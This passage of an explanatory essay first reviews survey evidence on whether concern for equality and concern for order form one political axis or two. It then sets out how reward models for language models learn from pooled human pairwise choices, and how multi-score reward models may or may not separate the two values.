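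Studies that measure values directly find a similar divide between eastern and western Europe. *Conservation Motivation, Social Equality and Left-Right Ideological Preferences*, by Hadarics, used the 2012 European Social Survey. In both halves of Europe, people who gave more weight to conservation, the group of values that includes order, were less egalitarian about cultural matters. In central and eastern Europe they were more egalitarian about economic matters, but in western Europe conservation had no relevant connection with economic egalitarianism. The western result on economic matters is close to what we would expect if equality and order were independent dimensions.

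*Political Conservatism and Left–Right Orientation in 28 Eastern and Western European Countries* used respondents' values to measure both resistance to change and acceptance of inequality in the 2006 and 2008 rounds of the same survey. In western countries, people who scored high on either tended to place themselves on the right. According to the researchers' summary on an LSE blog, this held for resistance to change in all 14 western countries in 2006 and in 13 in 2008. In formerly communist countries, the links were positive, negative or absent, and some changed between the two rounds. The western results support Jost's claim that resistance to change and acceptance of inequality both belong to the right. But they do not show that the same people hold both, since unrelated values can each predict a left–right position.

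Concern for equality might itself link cultural and economic views. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, compared 20,464 people's values with experts' ratings of the parties they had voted for. Values, especially universalism, shared 8 per cent of their variance with a party's cultural position and 4 per cent with its economic position. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen suggest that universalism could help explain why economically left-wing and culturally liberal positions tend to go together. But even if universalism accounted for both figures in full, it would by itself produce a correlation of only √(0.08 × 0.04), or about 0.06, between the two positions. The study also measures voters' choices among the available parties, so someone who picked a party for its stance on minorities is counted as choosing its tax policy too.

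Defenders of the single dimension have two further replies. The first is that careful surveys find it. In *Neoliberal Ideology and the Justification of Inequality in Capitalist Societies*, Azevedo, Jost and colleagues (2019) use high-quality American and British surveys, with several measures of ideology, to argue that the social and economic dimensions of ideology are intertwined. But both countries are rich democracies with long-established parties of left and right, and the theory of packages also predicts alignment there.

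The other reply is that formerly communist countries are a special case, as Jost and colleagues conceded in 2008. If people who need certainty defend whatever arrangement is familiar, they will defend inequality in Britain and equality in Bulgaria. This explanation keeps a single psychological motive but gives up the idea that equality and order are opposed by nature, because whether they conflict then depends on a country's history. It also doesn't account for all the exceptions, since significant negative correlations were still a good deal more common than positive ones for immigration and women's role outside the formerly communist countries.

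### Has alignment grown?

If packages come from politics, they can change when parties change. Malka and colleagues cite several studies that found Americans' cultural and economic views had become more closely aligned over recent decades. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen instead conclude from the literature that most people's opinions are no more consistent than in Converse's day. Both could be partly right if the growth in alignment has been among people who follow politics.

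The latest figures agree with that reading, though they cover a single point in time and can't show a trend. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) reports a correlation of +0.70 between social and economic positions in the United States, concentrated among the politically attentive. The median across countries was −0.015, and of the 83 countries where the researchers could test for constraint, only 19 had it. The most common division also varied by region. It was social liberalism in Europe, economics in Latin America, commitment to democracy in East Asian and Arab countries, and hostility to elites in Africa. Much of the evidence for a single axis comes from the United States, the country where that axis fits best. Even there, one set of views explains only about half of the variation in the other.

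Europeans' political views still seem to have two dimensions. Delespaul (2025), in *A Common Two-Dimensional Structure*, found comparable economic and cultural dimensions among voters in eight European democracies, although voters' positions on them differed between countries. Gidron and Tichelbaecker (2025), in *The European Ideological Space in Voters' Own Words*, asked people in ten Western democracies to explain the economic and cultural divides. Different groups gave the divides different meanings, and people closely associated the two. People can evidently connect economics and culture when they talk about politics without holding consistently left-wing or right-wing opinions on both.

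According to *Culture, Converse, and Constraint*, a 2025 conference paper based on the European Social Survey, Europeans' views on different cultural issues have become more closely linked, with climate change and immigration at the centre. This makes the cultural dimension more coherent but no closer to the economic one.

*The changing alignment of attitudes towards immigration and redistribution across Europe* provides the clearest evidence that the relationship between equality and order can change over time. In 2002, Europeans who favoured immigration were somewhat less likely to favour redistribution, but by 2020 the correlation was close to zero. This was mainly because the share of people who support both grew, especially in northern and western Europe since 2012. The share who reject both did not grow substantially.

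An invented example shows how one group can have this effect. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 support both immigration and redistribution, 30 support only immigration, 30 support only redistribution and 20 support neither. The correlation between the two views is −0.2. If five people from each of the groups that support only one policy come to support both, the correlation rises to −0.01. The consistent left has grown from 20 people to 30, while the consistent right has stayed at 20. The population has moved towards the American pattern, but knowing a person's view on one policy is now almost no help in predicting their view on the other.

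## What a single reward score can learn from human choices

When AI developers train a reward model on people's choices between a language model's outputs, each choice is in effect a ranking of two items. How well the resulting scores reflect both equality and order depends on which outputs people compare and whose choices the developers combine.

### From choices to a score

Annotators, the people who supply the choices, read a prompt and two responses and pick the response they prefer. From these choices, the reward model learns to give each response a single number called a scalar reward, r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It sets the probability that someone chooses response A over response B to

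σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The logistic function σ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when t is zero. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that people choose A 73 per cent of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which it does by reducing a total called the loss. Each choice adds −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) to the loss. A choice with a predicted probability of 73 per cent adds 0.31, and one with a predicted probability of 27 per cent adds 1.31. Only differences between rewards affect the loss, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

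Developers then train the language model to write responses with high rewards without drifting too far from its original behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the response's reward, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original behaviour. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the odds of writing A instead of B are multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 148 when β is 5. A small error in the rewards can therefore have a large effect on what the language model writes.

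### One score can combine two values

A single reward is not the same as a single axis from equality to order. Suppose a response promotes equality to degree E and order to degree O, and its reward is

r = aE + bO,

where a and b are positive weights. A response that does better on both values gets a higher reward. On a bipolar axis no response could do better on both. The reward is like the overall score in Rawls's diagram, one number that adds up two separate goods.

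A single reward score hides whether a choice was hard. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes a person as having several priorities that may favour different responses, and adds up the support for each response separately. If both totals are high and close together, the person is in conflict, and if both are low, the person is indifferent. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the totals. Someone who gives equality and order a weight of 8 each may agonise over giving up a unit of order to gain a unit of equality, while someone who gives each a weight of 0.1 hardly cares, but the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that either person will make the trade.

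Some kinds of equality may not affect the reward because they concern a pattern across many decisions. Imagine an AI system that gives one medical appointment a week to either the north or the south of a city, and an annotator who wants each side to get one of the next two. Asked about this week, the annotator prefers the north if next week's appointment goes south, and the south if it goes north. If both are equally likely, the annotator has no preference, and so answers like someone who doesn't care how the appointments are divided. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single outputs cannot reveal the most interdependent priorities of this kind, even to a researcher who suspects that they exist. A wish for each response to respect the law is easier to detect, since annotators can judge responses one at a time. Comparison data may therefore understate some people's concern for equality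 more than their concern for order.

### When every pair is the same trade-off

Suppose the weighted sum describes annotators perfectly, but in every training pair A offers one more unit of equality than B and one less unit of order. The difference between their rewards is a − b. If people choose A 73 per cent of the time, a − b must be 1, and many combinations of weights have that difference. The table shows what four of them predict for a new kind of pair, in which A offers one less unit of equality than B and two more units of order.

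| Weights (equality, order) | Chance of choosing A in training pairs | Chance of choosing A in the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 73% | 50% |
| (5, 4) | 73% | 95% |
| (1, 0) | 73% | 27% |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 73% | 18% |

Millions more choices between pairs of the original kind would not help, because all four sets of weights would fit them equally well. The weights in the last row even imply that people dislike order. On the frontier between two goods, choices determined only the ratio of the weights, but here they determine only the difference, because the Bradley–Terry model treats how consistently people choose as a measure of how strongly they prefer one response.

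Simple training methods would end up with the weights in the last row. If both weights start at zero, every training step that raises the weight on equality lowers the weight on order by the same amount, so they finish at 0.5 and −0.5. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which many developers use to keep models simple, has the same effect. The reward model then has a perfect bipolar axis even if every annotator values both equality and order. Large neural networks are more complicated, but their training also has to arrive at one of several solutions that fit the choices equally well.

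Other kinds of pairs solve the problem. If two responses differ only by one unit of equality, weights of (2, 1) predict that people will choose the more equal response 88 per cent of the time, and weights of (5, 4) predict 99 per cent. Pairs that trade equality for order at a different rate would also help. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains the general principle that rewards are comparable only between items or features linked by similar training comparisons.

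Testing the model on new pairs of the original kind would not reveal the error, because all four sets of weights would pass. Correct predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned the reasons for people's choices. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in reward models that write a critique of both responses before choosing one. When these models made the same choice as people, their critiques did not match the reasons people gave in 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

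### Pooling people who disagree

Reward models usually learn from the combined choices of many annotators, often without a record of who made which choice. Suppose half the annotators give equality a weight of 2 and order a weight of 0, and the other half do the reverse. If A offers one more unit of equality and one less of order than the alternative, its reward is 2 higher for the first half, who choose it 88 per cent of the time. Its reward is 2 lower for the second half, who choose it 12 per cent of the time. Overall, annotators choose A half the time, so the pooled model predicts 50 per cent, although every annotator has a clear preference.

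A population in which nobody cared about either value would also choose A half the time. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem when each person has a hidden set of weights. It proves that one comparison per person is enough to estimate the average direction of people's weights, and so to find the response with the highest average value, but not to determine how much people differ. Two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to recover the full distribution of weights. These results require pairs of responses that differ in every possible direction, so they do not apply to data in which every pair is the same trade-off.

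A second answer helps tell the two populations apart. If an interviewer asked each person about the same trade-off twice, 50 per cent of the indifferent population would give the same answer both times, compared with 79 per cent (0.88² + 0.12²) of the divided population.

Asking each person two different questions can also show whether people who value equality tend to value order too. Compare the divided population with a town of four equal groups, whose weights are (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Everyone judges one pair of responses that differs only in equality and another that differs only in order. In both populations, 69 per cent choose the more equal response and 69 per cent the more orderly one. But 44 per cent of the divided population make both choices, compared with 48 per cent of the town, because concern for equality and concern for order are perfectly opposed in the divided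 population and independent in the town. Detecting such a small difference requires a large sample and data that link each person's answers.

Offering people more than two options can also help. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices among three options can reveal how the values people place on different options vary together. With only pairwise comparisons pooled across people, researchers can at best set limits on the size of each group. For example, if 70 per cent of people prefer response A to response B, no more than 30 per cent can have B as their favourite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses such limits because pooled comparisons do not identify the groups' actual sizes.

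### The voting rule inside pooled training

When annotators disagree, a reward model still has to rank the responses, so training acts as a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this rule is the Borda count, which scores each response by how often people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to earlier work by Ernst Zermelo and by Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to reward models whose training data omit something that influenced the choices, such as who the annotator was. They call this missing information "hidden context".

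The proof is short. Assume unlimited data and a reward for each response that training can adjust freely. At the lowest loss, changing any one reward slightly brings no further improvement. For every response A, this requires

average of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = average of P(A beats B),

where both averages are over all the alternatives B, and P(A beats B) is the share of people who prefer A. The right-hand side is A's Borda count. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so the rewards must put the responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

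The Borda count records how many people prefer a response but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from this information and 20 per cent gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 units, but training lowers the reward for mentioning the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Pooled training does rank responses by average benefit when disagreement affects all of them in the same random way. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when people disagree about particular values.

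Borda counts also depend on which responses people compare. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators care only about equality and 40 per cent only about order, and that they choose without error among an equality response, a compromise and an order response. The Borda counts are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the equality response ranks first. If we add two paraphrases of the order response that everyone finds slightly worse than the original, the original beats both every time and its count rises to (0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.7. The equality response stays at 0.6 and falls to second place, although nobody's values have changed. This matters because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but developers then have to decide how to measure closeness.

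Annotators can influence the result by misreporting their preferences. In the original set of three, an annotator who favours the order response could hurt its stronger rival, whether that is the equality response or the compromise, by claiming to prefer the weaker one. If the reward has to be a fixed weighted sum of a response's features, training can also rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

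Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of pooling using a data set from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of its response pairs by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves. They measured how often each model gave a higher reward to a harmful response than to a safe one, using prompts designed to trick chatbots into causing harm.

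| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model used a single score, which weighted helpfulness and harmlessness in a proportion nobody had chosen. It judged helpfulness nearly as well as the model trained only on helpfulness, but it preferred harmful responses almost seven times as often as the harmlessness model did.

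### When no score fits the pooled choices

Reward models first turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, then calculate the reward from that list. If two responses to a prompt have the same embedding, they always get the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies what happens to pooled choices as embeddings become more detailed.

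Pooled choices can form a cycle that no set of rewards fits. Suppose that three responses about a protest stress equality, order and freedom, and that three equal groups of annotators rank them from best to worst as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equality | Order | Freedom |
| B | Order | Freedom | Equality |
| C | Freedom | Equality | Order |

Every group is consistent, yet two-thirds of people prefer equality to order, two-thirds prefer order to freedom, and two-thirds prefer freedom to equality. A single score predicts a two-thirds majority only if the winner's reward is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the loser's. Equality would then have to score 0.69 more than order, order 0.69 more than freedom, and freedom 0.69 more than equality, which is impossible. A single score fits these choices best when it gives all three values the same reward, which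 predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

Dong and colleagues measure how much higher a reward model's loss is than the loss of a model that knew every pooled probability exactly. They prove that this excess loss splits into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding preserves but that no single score can fit, or that the score in use fits badly. In the protest example, the lowest possible excess loss is about 0.057 for each comparison between different responses. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, this loss is all agreement cost. Order beats one of equality and freedom and loses to the other by the same margin, so if the embedding merges those two, order wins half the comparisons in the merged data. A single score can fit that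 even split perfectly, so the whole 0.057 becomes embedding loss.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P.

Here e is the average squared error in the pooled probabilities caused by merging responses, and P is a weighted share of the sets of three responses that form a cycle. A cycle counts only if each majority exceeds one half by at least δ. The symbol ℓ stands for ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The theorem covers scores whose predictions are no more extreme than the probabilities visible in the embedding. If each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions made by the smaller ones, then as the embedding grows, e cannot rise and a lower limit on P cannot fall.

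The researchers tested this on artificial data, ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi, and people's judgements of chatbot conversations. As they increased the number of dimensions in the embedding, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They also tried alternating between refitting the reward and shifting the responses towards those with high rewards. After ten rounds on artificial data, the total had increased.

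A reward model can ignore extra detail in an embedding and give the same rewards as before, so the lowest possible loss for a single score cannot rise when an embedding gains distinctions and loses none. If the total loss rises in an experiment with such embeddings, the cause must be how the researchers fitted or restricted the score. The more secure finding is that extra detail eventually stops helping, because the remaining errors come from disagreement that one score cannot represent.

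Cycles are also evidence about the number of dimensions. If all annotators had positions on one line, chose without error, and preferred responses closer to their own position, majority preferences could not form a cycle. The three groups in the protest example do not fit on such a line, since each response is some group's last choice. But none of the experiments used political values, so they do not show how common such cycles are when people judge responses about equality and order.

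### Whether the outputs differ enough

Even a reward model with several scores could not learn about a value if the available responses never differed on it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether language models produce enough variety. They used two dimensions that Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. These dimensions cover much of what people mean by order, as conformity and safety, but neither is about equality.

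The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a representative sample from each country. Each participant answered 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. For each prompt, they chose among four responses: two representing opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced response, and one that a language model had written by default. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression sides, where only 41 per cent of the human participants fell.

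The survey's scoring assumes that values are opposite ends of an axis, such as secular and traditional. A secular response scores 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0, and a person's position is the average of their scores. Someone who always picks the balanced response therefore gets the same score as someone who picks the secular response half the time and the traditional one the other half. The survey is good evidence that people differ more than the models did, but it cannot show whether these values exclude each other.

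Developers usually collect candidate responses by sampling from a model several times independently. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses this way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional response, and 30 per cent included one that expressed survival values. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably help. Asking one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60 and 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

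They also tested whether the extra variety improves learning. An AI judge labelled pairs of responses, always choosing the one closer to a particular value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on these labels. When the responses were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the judge rated the trained models closer to the value than the original model hardly more often than chance. With negatively correlated samples, it did so in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The judge applied the same standard throughout, so disagreement between annotators cannot explain the earlier failure. But because the same judge graded the results, the experiment shows that models learned the judge's idea of tradition, which may differ from that of traditional people.

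Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment data set, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can link each person's answers to look for groups with different priorities and test whether people who favour one value also favour another. Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness came from 115 annotators and has no record of who made each choice.

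To separate the weights people give to equality and order, some candidate responses would have to serve both values well, and others neither. Diversity alone does not ensure this. If a model asked for variety writes one answer that stresses equality and another that stresses order, every comparison between them is a trade-off, and a reward model could again learn a single axis, with equality at one end and order at the other, that the annotators do not share.

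## How reward models represent several value dimensions

A reward model can keep equality and order apart by giving each response several scores instead of one. Each person, or group of people, then has a weight for each score. If a response has scores s₁ to s_K and a person has weights w₁ to w_K, the response's reward for that person is

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K.

Suppose a response scores 3 for equality and 1 for order. Its reward is 8 for someone who weights both values at 2, 6 for someone who weights equality at 2 and order at 0, and 2 for someone who weights equality at 0 and order at 2.

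Each response has the same scores for everyone, but each person weights those scores differently. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call this low-rank reward modelling in *LoRe*. A table of 1,000 people's rewards for 100,000 responses has 100 million entries, but with eight scores per response and eight weights per person, 808,000 numbers determine them all. For a new person, the developer keeps the scores fixed and estimates only the weights from a few of that person's choices.

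LoRe requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, so they show only relative importance, as rankings do. If the only scores were for equality and order, a higher weight on one would always mean an equally lower weight on the other, whatever people valued.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allow negative weights, which LoRe does not. They compared the two designs on simulated users who often wanted opposite things. With one score, LoRe predicted 51 per cent of choices, no better than chance, because every user had to like the same direction. With two scores it reached 88.8 per cent, while their own model reached 89.0 per cent with one. One score that allows negative weights can therefore match two that allow only positive weights, so the number of scores in a reward model is a poor guide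 to how many values people hold.

### Dimensions chosen in advance

Developers can decide on the dimensions first and ask annotators to judge responses on each. The scores then have a clear meaning, but the judgements are expensive, and a value that nobody thought to include gets no score.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested how much information reward models contain about six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their benchmark, MRMBench, leaves a reward model unchanged and trains a small classifier to predict each quality from the numbers the model computes just before its final reward. If the classifier can separate harmful responses from harmless ones, those numbers contain information about harmlessness. Each test has about 1,000 responses, with two possible labels in the easy version and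 three in the hard one.

No reward model ranked high on every dimension. In the easy version, the best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.6 per cent and led on harmlessness with 90.9 per cent, but scored only 69.9 per cent on coherence. A 2-billion-parameter model was among the best on correctness (74.5 per cent) but among the worst on harmlessness (54.5 per cent). An ordinary chat model from the same family as the leader averaged 75.2 per cent, so preference training added less than one might expect.

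Some of these figures may reflect the classifier more than the reward models. Several unrelated models score exactly 90.9 per cent on complexity, which would happen if the classifier always gave the most common label. The uneven results could also arise without any conflict between the qualities. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may neglect some dimensions, or that training methods may balance them badly.

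### Axes from principal component analysis

Dimensions can also be found in the choices themselves. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start with 550,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction becomes a separate score, and together the scores make up a "decomposed reward model".

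The directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix

Σ = average of zzᵀ,

which contains the average product of every two entries in z. A matrix of this kind always has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. The axes would therefore be orthogonal whether people's concerns for equality and order were independent, opposed or identical.

People's choices hardly affect the axes, which describe how the responses differ rather than what people like about them. If someone had chosen the other response in a pair, z would have become −z, but zzᵀ would have stayed the same. Suppose that differences in equality and in order vary equally across pairs and have a correlation of −0.8, because most pairs trade one value for the other. The first axis is then equality minus order, which accounts for 90 per cent of the variation, and the second is their sum, which accounts for the other 10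 per cent. A developer could easily discard the second axis as unimportant, even if every annotator cared deeply about both values.

To learn whether people's values are independent, a researcher has to compare people's weights. Luo and colleagues make a related comparison between types of task. They find that the weights for storytelling and humour correlate at about 0.87, although the axes are orthogonal, while the weights for scientific rigour and chat correlate at −0.46.

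Their accuracy tests used two benchmarks, one covering chat, safety and reasoning, and the other covering user-friendliness, storytelling, creativity, scientific rigour and humour. For each category, the method used 15 examples from the first benchmark or 5 from the second to weight 100 axes, giving more weight to those that predicted the examples well. The table also shows results for the better of two sets of 100 random axes.

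| Reward model and benchmark | One score | Random axes | Principal component axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, chat, safety and reasoning | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 2B, style and rigour | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat, safety and reasoning | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, style and rigour | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

The gains over a single score are large for the smaller model, but random axes account for about 70 per cent of them. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adjusting the weights to a few relevant examples, whatever the axes are. Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 axes, and it was unstable with only three examples. The "users" in this experiment were categories such as humour rather than people, and a category is probably more consistent than a person.

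### Dimensions named by a language model

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, look for dimensions that people can interpret. A language model takes pairs of options and lists reasons someone might choose each. It groups the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions and describes a low and a high pole for each. It then compares many pairs of options on one dimension at a time, and a Bradley–Terry model turns those comparisons into a score for every option. A regression then finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts the scores, so the method can also score new options.

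In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, making 20 choices each. Among participants who only made choices, ten named dimensions predicted a person's remaining choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. They did at least as well as ten principal components. Other participants could also accept or remove each of the model's guesses about their preferences, which raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for the dilemmas but did not help for the films. Even so, people in the film experiment preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves, so someone's approval of a description is weak evidence that it predicts what they will do.

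Suppose one dimension ran from equality at the low end to order at the high end. The language model would have to judge which of two responses is nearer to order. If one response served both values well and the other served neither, the language model would probably call the difference negligible, and the method would record a tie. Both responses would then get the same score, halfway between a response that serves only equality and one that serves only order. On this dimension alone, the reward model would predict that people choose between them at random, although anyone who cares about either value would pick the response that serves both. People who prize both values and people who are indifferent to both would also get the same weight, zero.

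Wojtowicz and colleagues instructed the language model to describe one quality that an option can have more or less of, and forbade forced contrasts such as "Humor vs. Horror". Under these instructions, equality and order should become separate dimensions. The released code also contains instructions that the experiments did not use, which require each dimension to be a "REAL TRADEOFF" with supporters at both ends. These could easily produce an axis from equality to order. A developer's wording would then determine whether equality and order form one dimension or two, before anyone had made a choice.

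The ten dimensions for moral dilemmas still include some opposition. One of them, social harmony, runs from "individualistic" to "collectivist", so someone who values both personal goals and a close community belongs in the middle. Tradition and a preference for structure, both aspects of order, have their own dimensions, while equality has none. The dimensions are fairly independent, averaging 0.88 on a measure where 1 means no overlap. But this measure compares the options, not the people choosing between them, so it has the same limitation as the orthogonal axes.

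### Whether personal weights predict choices

Published results for low-rank models looked strong at first. The table shows the accuracy Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe and for an ordinary single-score reward model.

| Data | Choices from each new person | One score | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 40 annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 65.6% |
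| PRISM, conversations with chatbots | About 4 | 62.5% | 71.0% |

PRISM is the most relevant of these, because its 1,500 participants from 75 countries judged answers to prompts that often concerned values. But Eldagla and colleagues found an error in LoRe's released code, which stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation. When they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. They report that LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected the published figures, so the gains in the table are unreliable.

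Eldagla and colleagues then ran their own test. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part, fitted both, and measured how much accuracy fell without the personal part. They used PRISM and data from 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected with deliberately varied responses. Half of the 200 had supplied at least 225 comparisons.

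On Community Alignment, the model predicted about 67 per cent of new choices, 3 points more than the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 of a point. The result was the same with 5, 8, 10 or 20 scores, and among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For people outside the training data, estimating personal weights from 5 comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 comparisons gave no improvement over the shared weights.

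The method can detect personal differences when they are large. On simulated users with planted preferences, one shared direction predicted 52 per cent of choices, while using each user's own direction predicted 91 per cent. When the researchers planted two opposed groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent.

So in these two data sets, one shared set of weights predicts choices about as well as many sets do. People may still disagree, since about a third of choices on Community Alignment went against the prediction. Some of those choices may have been careless. Others may come from people who put equality first on schools and order first on crime, which no fixed set of weights can capture. The embedding may also leave out differences that matter to people, and Eldagla and colleagues accept that they could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently.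 A shared set of weights also does not imply a single axis from equality to order, because the weights on both can be positive.

A model with two scores can predict people's choices well without those scores representing equality and order, because a model that scores the sum and the difference of the two values can make exactly the same predictions, as with rotation in factor analysis. The data do fix each person's overall direction, so a researcher who had reliable directions for equality and order could still work out everyone's weights and correlate them. Such directions are hard to find. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting examples of the same six concepts, such as confidence and creativity. The two resulting directions for each concept had an average cosine of only 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. For repetition the cosine was −0.25.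 A measured link between equality and order might therefore depend on which language model wrote the examples.

To learn equality and order as separate dimensions, a reward model also needs data from people who weigh them differently. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that a learner needs to observe users whose weights together reveal every shared direction that matters. If everyone in the data cares about equality and order in the same proportion, their choices reveal only that one combination.

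Most tests of these methods concern helpfulness, safety and style. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a range of plausible weights for each new user and uses the same three data sets as LoRe. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that leading reward models perform poorly on personal preferences in general. The number of scores is usually a technical setting. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) lists defaults of 8 for LoRe and 16 for a similar method, and neither figure is an estimate of how many values people have.

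*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) is one of the few studies to consider politics. It approximates the preferences of groups with different political ideologies using weighted mixtures of several AI models, and the error falls as the number of models rises. This is weak evidence about the number of political dimensions, because adding models to a mixture always lets it fit the same data at least as well. The mixtures also combine whole models rather than scores for values such as equality.

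### Combining the scores

A language model has to write one response, so developers need a rule for turning several scores into a decision. The usual rule is the weighted sum, but it can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three responses are available:

| Response | Equality | Order | Sum with equal weights | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
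| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose response A scores 10 on equality and 0 on order, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. Neither A nor B scores higher than C on both values, so C is on the frontier. If equality has a weight of p and order a weight of 1 − p, the rewards for A, B and C are 10p, 10(1 − p) and 4. The higher of the first two is always at least 5, so C never gets the highest reward. The frontier is non-convex at C because C lies below the straight line from A to B. If C scored 6 on both values, it would get the highest reward whenever p was between 0.4 and 0.6.

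A rule that compares the lower of each response's two scores and picks the highest would choose C. So would a rule that sets a minimum level, such as "maximise equality, provided that order is at least 3". *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that pursues a main goal while enforcing lower bounds on others. These rules suit people who think that a good result for one value can't make up for a very bad result for the other.

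Minimum levels are hard to define because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. An order score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and the zero point can even change from one prompt to the next. Weighted sums avoid this problem. A developer could instead require each response to be at least as good on order as a reference response, but someone has to choose the reference. The minimum must also apply to every response separately. If order only has to average 3, a model that writes A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent meets the requirement with an average equality of 7, well above C's 4.

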